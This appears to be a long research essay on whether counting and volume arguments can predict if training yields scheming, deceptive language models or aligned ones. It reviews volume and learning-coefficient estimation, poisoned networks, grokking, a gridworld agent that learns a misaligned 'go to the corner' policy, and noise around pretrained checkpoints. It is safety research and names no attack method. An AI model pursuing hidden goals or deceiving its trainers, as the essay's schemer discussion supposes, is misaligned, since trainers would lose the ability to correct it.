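Estimating a volume from random directions can give a result that is far too small. Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume is 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance to the surface to about 1.41. The estimated ratio is therefore 1.41¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, which is too small by 850 orders of magnitude. With the same mix of axes in 31 million dimensions, the shortfall would be 26 million orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in directions with almost no component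 along the short axes, which random sampling will almost never find.

The probability of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. In practice, each estimate is therefore a lower bound, and the larger of two estimates is the better one.

Preconditioning means sampling directions with a bias towards the flat axes, then correcting for the bias. In the example, we could stretch the sampled directions tenfold along the long axes and shrink them tenfold along the short ones. In the rescaled coordinates the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 10, and every direction gives the exact answer, 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

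For a real network, researchers have to guess which axes are long. Scherlis and Belrose tried several guesses on their small digit classifier. The full matrix of curvatures, which would be perfect for an ellipsoid, hardly helped. Using only the curvature along each weight worked much better. They found this surprising, and suggest that the flattest directions close to the anchor may be slightly misaligned with those in which the region extends farthest. For large networks, they use the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. On Pythia 31M, this raised the estimate by several times the spread of the original samples, so drawing more directions would not have had the same effect.

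It is still unclear how close the improved estimates are to the true values, which is a serious problem for comparisons. If one estimate is too small by a million nats and the other by two million, the difference between them will be off by a million nats.

The published volume estimates also use the initialisation Gaussian, whereas the repaired counting argument needs one centred on the checkpoint. Changing the density in the integral is easy, but sampling directions becomes harder because those pointing back towards the checkpoint now contain more of the Gaussian's mass. If the distance term is 100 nats, this effect alone can make the estimate from a typical random direction up to 100 nats too low. The sampling would have to favour directions towards the checkpoint as well as flat ones.

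### How precise a comparison would have to be

The earlier figure for Pythia 31M, 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), corresponds to about 8 × 10⁸ nats. To measure a gap of 50 nats by subtracting two figures of that size, we would need to know them to within about 6 parts in 100 million. Rounding the exponent to 3.6 × 10⁸ alone leaves an uncertainty of more than 11 million nats either way, which is over 200,000 times the gap.

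A Gaussian centred on the checkpoint would probably make the figures smaller, because if it is narrow, directions in which the region is wider than the Gaussian add almost nothing to the total. If only 1% of Pythia's 31 million weights contributed, at 2 nats each, the total would be 620,000 nats, and measuring a gap of 50 nats would require an accuracy of 8 parts in 100,000. This requirement is much less demanding, but still far stricter than a method with unknown error can be assumed to meet.

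LLCs are smaller numbers, but estimating them raises the same difficulty. At a million examples, a difference of 50 nats corresponds to a difference of 3.6 in the LLC (λ). If both solutions have an LLC of about 10,000, detecting that difference requires each estimate to be accurate to a few hundredths of a percent. The error in Lakkapragada's matrix test was about 13%. Even perfect LLCs would leave out the distance and constant terms. Present methods are better suited to large differences, such as those between networks that generalise well and networks deliberately trained to generalise badly.

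### Estimating the difference directly

Physicists usually estimate the difference in free energy between two states of a molecule by turning one state into the other in small steps and adding up the average change in energy along the way, a method called thermodynamic integration. Researchers could do something similar with an aligned network and a deceptive network trained from one checkpoint. They would apply the same displacement v to both sets of weights and sample v under a total loss that changes gradually from the aligned network's to the deceptive network's. Each total loss includes the Gaussian around the checkpoint. They would then average the gap between the two total losses at each stage and integrate over the stages, which gives the difference in free energy without calculating the two huge free energies themselves.

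Scherlis and Belrose mention thermodynamic integration as a slow but accurate way to estimate single volumes, which could then be used to check their fast method.

Using the same random noise to sample around both solutions could mean that far fewer samples are needed. Suppose the data constrain a million directions around the aligned solution, and all but 20 of those directions around the deceptive one. The LLCs are then 500,000 and 499,990. If researchers sample the two separately, the difference between paired samples fluctuates by about 1,000 units, and measuring the gap to within 1 unit takes about a million independent pairs. If both chains use the same random noise and respond to it identically in the shared directions, those fluctuations cancel. The remaining fluctuation, from the other 20 directions, is only about 3 units, so ten independent pairs are enough.

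Real networks would not respond identically, and their small systematic differences are part of the quantity being estimated. If each of a million constrained directions were 0.01% steeper around the aligned solution, that alone would move the log odds by 50 nats. Direct estimation avoids the need for an accuracy of 6 parts in 100 million, but it needs the samplers described above to settle properly at every stage.

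Restricting training to a small number of adjustable parameters would shrink the problem further. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites a finding that 200 such parameters were enough for a language model with 335 million weights to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Volumes in a 200-dimensional space would probably be a few thousand nats at most, so a gap of 50 nats would stand out. But the result would hold only for runs that train within such a space, and developers often change all the weights.

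### Models that are not at a minimum

The discussion so far assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss. Developers often stop earlier, and Chen and Murfet think the weights of language models are unlikely to be at a minimum. The LLC is undefined away from a minimum, because the volume law measures excess loss relative to one, but the estimation procedure still returns a number.

For the loss w² with nβ = 1,000, the LLC at the minimum is ½. If training stops at w = 0.02, the loss is only 0.0004 above its minimum. With a weak spring (γ = 1), the chain moves to the minimum and the LLC estimate is 0.10. With γ = 2,000, the spring keeps the chain between the minimum and the stopping point, and the estimate is −0.05. If training stops at w = 0.1, the estimate is −9.5 even with the weak spring.

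When the spring is weak, the estimate falls by nβ times the amount by which the chain can still reduce the loss. With a million examples and the standard temperature, a remaining reduction of 0.0001 nats lowers the estimate by about 7 units. A comparison between two solutions could therefore depend on which run stopped closer to its minimum. Using nβ = 10 makes this error negligible, which may be partly why estimates for language models look sensible, but it also causes the coarse resolution described earlier.

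A stronger spring or a shorter chain makes negative estimates less common, but the chain then explores less of the region. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent cases by hand from their experiments on an image classifier, and report that these were rare. In their toy model of polygons, Chen and colleagues saw chains that started at higher-loss solutions drop into a different solution with lower loss. They ran ten chains per solution and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. Their estimates ranked the solutions as the theory predicted, but discarding the chains that left a solution can make it look more stable than it is.

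Even at a true minimum, the LLC estimate can depend on how far the chain moves from it. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that one must choose the size of the neighbourhood, and that the neighbourhood's learning coefficient is the smallest of any solution inside it. With the earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴, the solution at (0, 1) has an LLC of ½ in a small neighbourhood. If the radius is greater than 1, the neighbourhood also includes solutions on the other axis, and the LLC drops to ¼.

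Scherlis and Belrose measure KL divergence from the anchor, which is zero at the anchor and positive wherever the outputs differ. The anchor is therefore always a minimum of the KL divergence, so their local volume is well defined even for a half-trained model, which may not be at a minimum of the training loss. But the counting argument is about all the weights that fit the training data, and this volume measures something else. If training stopped early, the KL region leaves out nearby weights that fit the data better whenever their outputs differ from the anchor's by more than the cutoff, and those may be the weights that further training would reach.

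## Whether larger regions are more likely to be reached

Knowing the exact volumes of two regions doesn't help predict where training will end unless runs tend to end in the larger one. The rebuilt argument took its log odds from an idealised Bayesian learner, but developers train with gradient descent. The volume hypothesis, that gradient descent tends to end in larger regions, is supposed to connect the two. Researchers have tested it mostly on small image classifiers, with mixed results.

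### Strong and weak versions

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, training draws its final weights from the Bayesian posterior, so the log odds formula gives the real odds. They think this is probably false for real networks and use it only as a starting point.

Under the weaker version, called the basin volume hypothesis, the probability that training ends in a given region is still proportional to the region's volume, but the final weights can follow any distribution within that region.

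They also endorse the looser version mentioned earlier, in which the volume ratio only has to outweigh the density ratio. If one region is larger by 50 nats, the densities can shift the log odds by up to 50 nats in either direction, so the log odds lie between 0 and 100 nats. The larger region is still more likely to be reached, but the odds could be close to even. Someone who accepts only this version can therefore predict which kind of solution is more likely, but not how confident to be.

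### Why the strong version fails

The problem appears even in a loss with two weights, ½(5w₁² + w₂²), which is five times as steeply curved along w₁ as along w₂. Suppose the starting weights come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. Gradient descent with very small steps multiplies w₁ by e^(−5t) and w₂ by e^(−t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. At t = 3, the cloud of weights is about 163,000 times narrower along w₁ than along w₂, and the ratio keeps growing exponentially.

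With plenty of data, the posterior is also narrower along w₁, but only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the spread along the steep direction far too fast to match the posterior.

Adding noise to each step can fix this if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The cloud then settles into the shape of the posterior, which is why the Langevin samplers in the previous section work in principle. But the noise in SGD comes from the random choice of examples and tends to be stronger in steeper directions. If its variance were exactly proportional to the curvature, the cloud would settle to the same width along both weights.

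*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a stable distribution around an optimum, and that suitable settings can make this distribution approximate a posterior. Developers don't choose settings for that purpose, though, and a distribution around one optimum has no bearing on which optimum a run reaches.

The failure in the two-weight example occurs inside a single valley, so it isn't evidence against the basin version. But if aligned and deceptive solutions lie in the same valley, as classes A and B did in the earlier toy case, the basin version gives no prediction about which class a run will end in. We would have only the strong version's prediction, which we have good reason to distrust.

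### Guessing weights at random

Early evidence for the hypothesis was encouraging. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on tasks with two possible answers. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, and recorded its answers on a set of test examples. They counted networks with the same test answers as the same function. For each function, they then compared how often training found it with its posterior probability, which is how often it would appear among random networks that fit the training data.

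The two probabilities correlated closely across several architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves to a first approximation like a Bayesian sampler, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size.

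They could not sample random networks directly, because almost none fit the training data, so they used an approximation that becomes exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also treated networks that give the same answers on the test examples as one function. A schemer and an aligned model that agree on those examples would therefore be counted together, and a close match between the two probabilities would give no information about how often each kind of model occurs.

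Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by using very few training examples. Their "guess-and-check" method draws weights at random until a network gets every training example right. This method and another that uses no gradients both had test accuracy comparable to SGD's. If random guessing generalises as well as SGD, the architecture must account for most of the generalisation.

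That result did not hold up well. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match to Chiang et al.'s choice to draw SGD's starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce very large outputs, so once a network classifies the training examples correctly, its loss is tiny, the gradients almost vanish, and SGD effectively stops. Guess-and-check is not affected, because rescaling a layer in these networks changes the size of the outputs but not which answer scores highest.

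Peleg and Hein used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. So the networks that generalise best occupy a small part of the zero-error volume, but SGD still finds them. Wider networks did better under SGD but hardly changed under guess-and-check, while deeper networks did worse under both.

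Sixteen images is an extreme case. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out that Yang and colleagues had found the opposite using more data and a method from molecular dynamics. In many of the models Yang and colleagues studied, most of the low-loss volume consisted of solutions that generalised at least as well as those found by SGD. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

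Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so a region's volume is the number of weight settings in it. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, far too many to list every setting, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tracks training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination of accuracies adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to accept a move back there. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, they can calculate how many settings each contains from its accumulated penalty. The longest run took 645 hours.

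The table below gives the results for the smallest network on handwritten digits. The "random" column gives the most common test accuracy among settings with no training errors.

| Training images | Random | Gradient descent on all images | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

SGD's lead fell from 27 percentage points to 7. The pattern was similar for two other architectures and for pictures of clothing, although in a few cases the lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead in every case, by 5 to 14 points.

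Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. This seems right for accuracy, but a counting argument depends on the comparison in nats, where the conclusion is less secure. They also found that the volume becomes more sharply concentrated around its most common accuracy as the training set grows. If the logarithm of the volume falls with the square of the distance from that peak, cutting SGD's lead from 27.4 points to 6.7 reduces the gap in nats about 17-fold, provided the curve stays equally sharp. If the curve becomes 17 times sharper, SGD's typical end point is just as improbable under random sampling as before.

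### Poisoned networks

Another way to test the hypothesis is to look for bad solutions that training could have reached but didn't. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) built such solutions by "poisoning" the loss, which meant training networks to classify the ordinary training examples correctly and a second set of examples incorrectly. A large enough network can do both, so it fits the training data perfectly and fails elsewhere.

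They first trained a network normally to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, and saved its weights every ten epochs (passes through the data). From each saved point, they then trained with the poisoned loss. Every time, they found a bad solution close by, with nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on test points, where guessing gives 50%. The normal run went past all of these bad solutions and finished with 98.5% test accuracy.

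Here bad solutions were close to the whole training path and training still avoided them, so being nearby is not enough for a run to reach a solution. This matters for arguments that schemers must be close to the checkpoint because there are so many of them.

Huang and colleagues explain this by volume. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network got 97.1% of the test images right and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both had perfect training accuracy. They estimated each region's volume from its width in 3,000 random directions, and the volumes differed by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because in a network with 270,000 weights, a region only 9% wider in every direction is 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

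Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with their improved estimator on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network again ended with the smaller volume. They could detect the difference using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved almost identically. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when the poisoned network's performance on ordinary test images began to diverge from its performance on poisoned ones.

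Their explanation is that volume shrinks as a network learns, and the poison at first slowed all learning. Volume therefore partly measures how much a network has learned. Comparing the volumes of two solutions can be misleading if one has had less time to fit the data.

The poisoned comparisons have a more basic problem, which is that a poisoned network has to fit extra examples, and each one is likely to constrain its weights further. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* controls for this by adding correctly labelled examples instead. In image classification, networks trained on more correct data also had smaller volumes, measured by their loss on the original small dataset, yet they generalised far better. In one case, test accuracy was 67.5% after training on 0.1% of the digit images and 97.7% after training on all of them.

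A solution may have a small volume only because it satisfies more constraints than the training data impose, so a small volume doesn't show that the solution is bad. However, poisoned examples shrank the volume more than the same number of correct ones, so badness also seems to reduce volume. If researchers deliberately train a model to be deceptive using extra examples of deception, its volume may likewise be small partly because of the extra examples.

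The digit result still supports the volume hypothesis in one respect. The excellent solution also fits the small dataset, but training runs on that dataset never reach it, and its region is smaller than those of the solutions they do reach. The pattern failed on the spiral task and on modular arithmetic (arithmetic on a clock face), where training with enough data sometimes ended in smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests that there may be so many of these small regions that their combined volume exceeds that of the larger ones. This defence is reasonable because the hypothesis concerns total volume, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring one solution at a time, since nobody has counted the others.

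### Predicting which networks learn

If volume affects which solutions training finds, it might also help to predict which networks learn a task. Researchers at EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose work, tried this with the same kind of volume estimate. They first measured the volume around untrained networks, varying the number of layers, the size of the weights and the activation function, the simple non-linear operation that each unit applies to its input. Earlier work had suggested that deeper networks with larger weights represent more complex functions, so they expected these networks to have smaller volumes, but they didn't find this.

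EleutherAI then trained networks on modular addition. Volumes generally fell during training, as before, but they did not predict which networks would learn. Networks using ReLU and networks using GELU, two common activation functions, had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks eventually generalised. EleutherAI concluded that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias.

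This result is stronger evidence against using volume as a general forecasting tool than against the basin version, which compares two regions of one architecture under one prior. ReLU and GELU networks have different landscapes, and each training run uses only one of them. Speed of learning also depends on the path training takes, which the basin version leaves out.

### Moving between regions that both fit

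Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking, the late and sudden generalisation that Hubinger cited as a sign of low path-dependence. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) treats grokking as a move from a low-loss region where the network memorises the examples to another where it computes the sum. Since the network fits the data in both regions, this resembles the comparison between schemers and aligned models more closely than most experiments do.

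The paper gives exact LLCs for a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. For addition modulo a prime p, each distinct hidden unit in a typical solution adds (3p − 1)/2 to the LLC, as long as the network is not too wide. With p = 53, that is 79 per unit, so a solution that needs fewer distinct units has a much lower LLC. In its analysis, the generalising region has the lower LLC, and LLC estimates during training tracked the onset of generalisation.

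Cullen and colleagues separate two questions that the volume hypothesis tends to merge. The LLC ranks the regions by how strongly a Bayesian learner would prefer them, but it does not determine when SGD moves from one to the other. The dataset in a grokking experiment is fixed, so the delay before generalization can't come from the posterior shifting as more examples arrive.

With 1,400 training examples, a difference of one hidden unit in the example changes the log posterior odds by about 570 nats, if the large-sample formula applies to so few examples. This corresponds to odds of more than 10²⁴⁰ to 1. Even at those odds, a run can spend most of its time in the region that the Bayesian learner would almost never choose, and a developer who stopped early would get the memorising network. Later training stages can be short, so a strong preference in the posterior is a poor guide to where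 they end.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found evidence for the opposite on the same type of task. When it extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose greatly, but the measured volume shrank steadily. This suggests that the network moved from a large region to a small one.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. The networks were different, and a region can have a lower LLC but a smaller volume at a given tolerance, because the LLC leaves out the constant. But anyone using grokking as evidence for the volume hypothesis has to decide which measure counts, because training eventually moved to the region preferred under one measure and away from the region preferred under the other.

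### Agents that go to the corner

Developers often use reinforcement learning in later training, so it matters whether the theory applies to it. The theorem of Elliott and colleagues covers a Bayesian version, in which the learner weights each policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) by e^(−nG), where n is the number of attempts and G is the policy's estimated regret. The estimate includes attempts by earlier versions of the agent, and reweights each attempt by how likely the policy would have been to take the same actions.

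Watanabe's free energy formula provably still holds with regret in place of loss in a small region around a local minimum of the regret.

The main assumption, that no attempt can beat the best average return from its starting point, holds if the environment responds predictably and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail if outcomes depend partly on chance. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the theorem also requires a limit on how much the estimated regret of neighbouring policies can fluctuate. The main assumption guarantees this limit only for optimal policies, so it has to be checked separately for the others. That is awkward because the worrying comparison is between an optimal aligned policy and a simpler one with slightly more regret, which is the case the critical sample size applies to.

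Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on the mouse and the cheese. The mouse moves on an 11-by-11 grid and earns less reward the longer it takes to reach the cheese. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward, and earlier work they cite found that the agent learns to go to the corner. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, training doesn't favor going to the corner. The interesting cases mix these two ways of placing the cheese.

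They tried 12 combinations of the mixture and the penalty for delay, with 14 or 15 runs of each. Agents that switched from the corner to the cheese did so fairly suddenly, and at each switch the regret dropped and the estimated LLC rose, as the theory had predicted. The agents skipped the settled corner-seeking stage when the penalty for delay was weakest and the cheese was more often placed at random.

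The gridworld is a useful small model of how training can find a simple misaligned policy first. It is weaker evidence for a counting argument about schemers, because the cheese-seeking policy earns more reward. Continuing to reduce regret therefore eventually favors switching to that policy, whatever the volumes are. The experiment tests the trade-off between simplicity and performance, not what happens when performance is tied.

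The last stage, when the estimated LLC slowly falls, comes closest to a tie. Elliott and colleagues interpret this fall as SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. That fits the volume hypothesis, but only how the network implements one behaviour changes. It doesn't show that SGD would replace one behaviour with a simpler one that earned the same reward.

They also acknowledge that nobody has formally characterised how the posterior relates to the distribution of SGD's end points. They compare the two kinds of learning by treating the attempts that SGD has seen so far as the Bayesian learner's data, but they leave open how to account for an optimiser that moves locally and follows gradients. Chen and colleagues, who studied the polygons, proposed that every sudden change during training has a corresponding jump in the posterior. This is still a hypothesis, and even if it is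 true, the converse would not follow, because the posterior could jump to a region that SGD never reaches.

### What changes from a checkpoint

Nearly all of these experiments start from random weights, and the basin version of the argument partly depends on this. Scherlis and Belrose say that the starting distribution makes the process fair between regions, while the optimiser makes it fair within them. When starts are spread over the whole prior, there is a good chance that many of them lead to a large region, but training from a single checkpoint removes that spread.

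In the earlier example with two valleys, the right valley held 91% of the low-loss volume. A run that starts left of the ridge will still end on the left every time, unless noise carries it across. With enough noise and time, it would visit the right valley more often than the left, as the strong hypothesis requires. But crossings become exponentially rarer as the ridge gets higher. Raising the ridge from 10 to 20 times the noise level makes crossings roughly 22,000 times rarer, so the right valley's size may not matter during a real run.

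The odds also split differently into a volume ratio and a density ratio, because both are relative to the distribution of starting weights. Before training, the density is the same everywhere, so the volume ratio alone determines the odds. If the starting distribution is a single point, every region that doesn't contain the checkpoint has zero volume, and the ratio is meaningless. We can use a Gaussian around the checkpoint instead, but real runs all start at the checkpoint. The density is therefore uneven from the first step, and we have no reason to expect the volume ratio to dominate early on.

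The spiral experiment of Huang and colleagues comes closest to a test from a checkpoint, because the saved weights along the path were partly trained networks. From the same saved weights, ordinary training continued to a good solution, while poisoned training went to a bad one nearby. This supports the idea that runs avoid small regions close to their starting point. But the ordinary run continued with the same data. A new training stage brings new data or a new reward, which can push the weights in directions the earlier path never took, much as the poisoned training did.

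Training runs that start from a pretrained network are usually much more stable, as Kwok and colleagues found, so repeated runs may well finish in one connected low-loss region. If they do, the basin version can't predict the outcome, because there is only one basin. We could still divide that region by behaviour, into an aligned part and a deceptive part, and compare their volumes. But this comparison is useful only if SGD spreads its end points fairly within the region, and the quadratic example gives us reason to doubt that.

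The most direct test would repeat Mingard and colleagues' comparison, starting from a checkpoint. Researchers would train thousands of copies of a small pretrained model with different random seeds and count how often each behaviour appears on inputs outside the training data. They would then sample low-loss weights from a Gaussian around the checkpoint and count the same behaviours. If a behaviour with ten times the volume also appeared ten times as often after training, the volume hypothesis would hold for that checkpoint and training procedure. If the frequencies were unrelated to the volumes, measuring volumes more accurately would not help predict what training produces.

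## What has been found around pretrained checkpoints

Researchers have counted the behaviours of models with random weights near a checkpoint, and of models produced by repeated training runs from a checkpoint. They used different models for the two counts and did not look for schemers in either.

### Random guesses near the checkpoint

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added independent Gaussian noise to every weight of a pretrained model and tested the result on a task, without any training. Their *solution density* δ(m) is the probability that such a change raises the model's score by at least m:

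δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the checkpoint, s is the score, and ε is noise with standard deviation σ = 0.005 per weight. This Gaussian is centred on the checkpoint, as it must be for the repaired counting argument.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, almost none of the noisy copies of the smallest model scored at least as well as the original, while 64% of the largest model's copies did. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

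If noise changed only a few answers, and fixed as many as it broke, about half the copies would match or beat the original by luck, so a share of 64% is less impressive than it may seem. Much of the rise with size may therefore mean only that larger models tolerate this amount of noise. The density also rose with size when Gan and Isola required a 5% gain in accuracy. This is better evidence, because such a gain is hard to get by luck on a test with over a thousand questions.

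The copies also became steadily more varied as model size increased. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings, which gives 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Noise that made a copy better at one task often made it worse at another.

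Pretraining on varied data seems to put this variety of behaviours near the checkpoint. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue several types of curve, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves. Random changes to its weights then produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a test line well. The same changes had almost no effect on the outputs of an untrained network. A network trained only on straight lines already continued the test line almost perfectly, and random changes to its weights made little difference.

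Gan and Isola turned random guessing into a training method. They made 5,000 noisy copies of a pretrained model, tested them on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and took a majority vote on each new question. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat three standard methods, including the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, on models of up to 8 billion weights. But the main comparison was between the vote of 50 copies and a single answer from each model trained with PPO or GRPO. Voting also improved the standard methods, and the best single copy did much worse than the vote of 50.

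Much of the gain came from formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the GSM8K results for a model with 3 billion weights. On 19.0% of the test questions, the original model had solved the problem but written its answer in a form the answer checker rejected. On another 12.3%, the original model's wrong answer was replaced by a correct one, so about three fifths of the newly accepted answers required no improvement in mathematics.

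### The same gains without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar gains without changing the model's weights. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. They drew one random number for each token and added that same number to the token's logit at every step and on every question. Each set of random numbers makes some tokens slightly more likely and others less, so it acts like a slightly different model. They then selected the best sets and took a vote, as Gan and Isola had done.

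On a set of competition maths problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight model, from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same number of weight perturbations reached 74.7%. Voting over ordinary random answers from the unmodified model, with no selection, reached 77.7%. Success with the voting method is therefore poor evidence that the weights near a checkpoint contain experts.

Selection matters more with weaker models, but it can favor copies that score well by guessing. On a chemistry task, perturbing the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model and selecting the best copies gave 24.9% accuracy, while voting over the unperturbed model's answers never got above 6.9%. But the selected copies were mainly guessing one label. Together they answered 76% of the questions with the label that was most often correct, and giving that label every time would have scored 31.9%.

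These results don't refute the solution density measurements, which score one copy at a time without voting. But they suggest that noise in the weights may work mostly by shifting the logits. Dufour and colleagues tested this on OLMo with a linear approximation, which assumes that each logit changes in proportion to the noise. It predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token at σ = 0.001, 47.2% at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at σ = 0.005, so if Qwen behaves like OLMo, simple logit shifts explain less than half of the changes their noise caused in the preferred token. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure around a checkpoint. The largest language model they tested had 7 billion weights, well below the largest model in the density measurements.

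The log odds formula compares regions where the loss on the new data is close to a minimum, so even a real improvement in score doesn't make a copy a solution in this sense. If a copy scores five points higher, further training may still lower its loss, and its logits may have changed in ways the score doesn't measure. With 5,000 random draws, we can expect to find only regions that hold at least about 1/5,000 of the Gaussian's probability, which is 8.5 nats below the whole on a log scale. The regions where training runs end are probably far smaller.

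The width of the Gaussian is another problem. The gap in squared distance that came to 100 nats in the worked example would come to 4,000 at σ = 0.005. There is no reason to expect the width at which random guessing works well to match the scatter of real training runs.

### One constant shift per layer

Fine-tuning may need to change very little. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) froze the model and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added to the hidden state for every input.

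Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this constant shift raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA, a popular method that trains small extra matrices and can change each input differently, reached 0.745. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift had about 40,000 trainable numbers and LoRA had 9.2 million.

Since the shift is the same for every question, only the original model can distinguish one question from another. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that fine-tuning mostly activates it. They tested this with six rules for sorting lists of made-up words, on four models. Training the shift worked only if a simple linear formula could already read the rule's answer from the unmodified model's hidden states. It worked for sorting by first letter, for example, but performance stayed near chance on a rule based on the number of vowels. A developer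 could check this before a training run.

Pretraining creates these abilities at different times. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, trained shifts could make OLMo-2-7B answer in 7 or 8 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, and after 105 billion tokens, in 38 to 41. LoRA could make it answer in at least 40 at both checkpoints, so the early model could also learn to write in nearly all of them, but it needed a more complicated change than a shift.

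Gröger and colleagues also measured how far they could rotate or rescale a trained shift before it lost half its effect. The set of shifts that still work, which they call a region, varied in width between behaviours. They also repeated Gan and Isola's random search on the weights, making 300 noisy copies of the model at each of several noise levels. They kept the 20 copies that did best on 32 questions and tested them on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert if it scored at least 0.10 above the original model and still wrote fluently.

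The search found GSM8K experts in 12 of the 18 models. It did much worse on nine other behaviours, such as copying the input or answering in bullet points, where it found experts for 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. For six of the nine it found none in any model. These six included the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, which were answering in French, answering like a pirate and answering like a grumpy critic. Across all combinations, it found experts for none of the quarter with the narrowest regions and 17% of the quarter with the widest.

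Random search is therefore more likely to find behaviours with wide regions. The comparison is indirect because the search changed weights, while the widths describe shifts in hidden states. Training can also reach narrow regions when it targets them. Trained shifts produced even the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, though less reliably than the other six. Width would matter more if two behaviours earned the same reward, but these experiments include no such case.

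The widths also depend on the starting checkpoint. For ten behaviours of OLMo-2-7B, the regions covered about 17% of the tested area at the end of the first stage of pretraining, 40% in the released base model and 78% after supervised fine-tuning. A local count for the base model may therefore be wrong for the reinforcement learning stage that follows.

Pretraining thus seems to determine which skills and styles have wide regions near the checkpoint, but this is weak evidence about goals. A model can talk like a pirate without having a pirate's goals, and a noisy copy that does better at arithmetic could have any goal or none. The counting argument is about what a model pursues across many situations, including ones where deceiving its trainers would further its goals. The same random search could estimate how common such goals are near a checkpoint, but only with a reliable test for them.

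### Repeating one fine-tuning run

Training repeatedly from the same checkpoint directly measures the distribution of solutions that training reaches. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small new output layer.

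Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the usual kind. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. "The judge phoned the baker" doesn't imply "the baker phoned the judge", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. Accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so runs that scored about the same on the ordinary test had learned different rules.

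Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss along straight lines between these trained models. The models fell into two clusters, with large humps in the loss between clusters and much smaller ones within them. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to syntax. A model's cluster predicted its behaviour on the trick sentences much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

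On a second task, recognising paraphrased questions, some runs near the boundary between clusters drifted into the larger one during training, while runs well inside either cluster became more firmly settled there. So runs from the same pretrained model don't always end in a single connected region, although pretraining usually makes a single region more likely.

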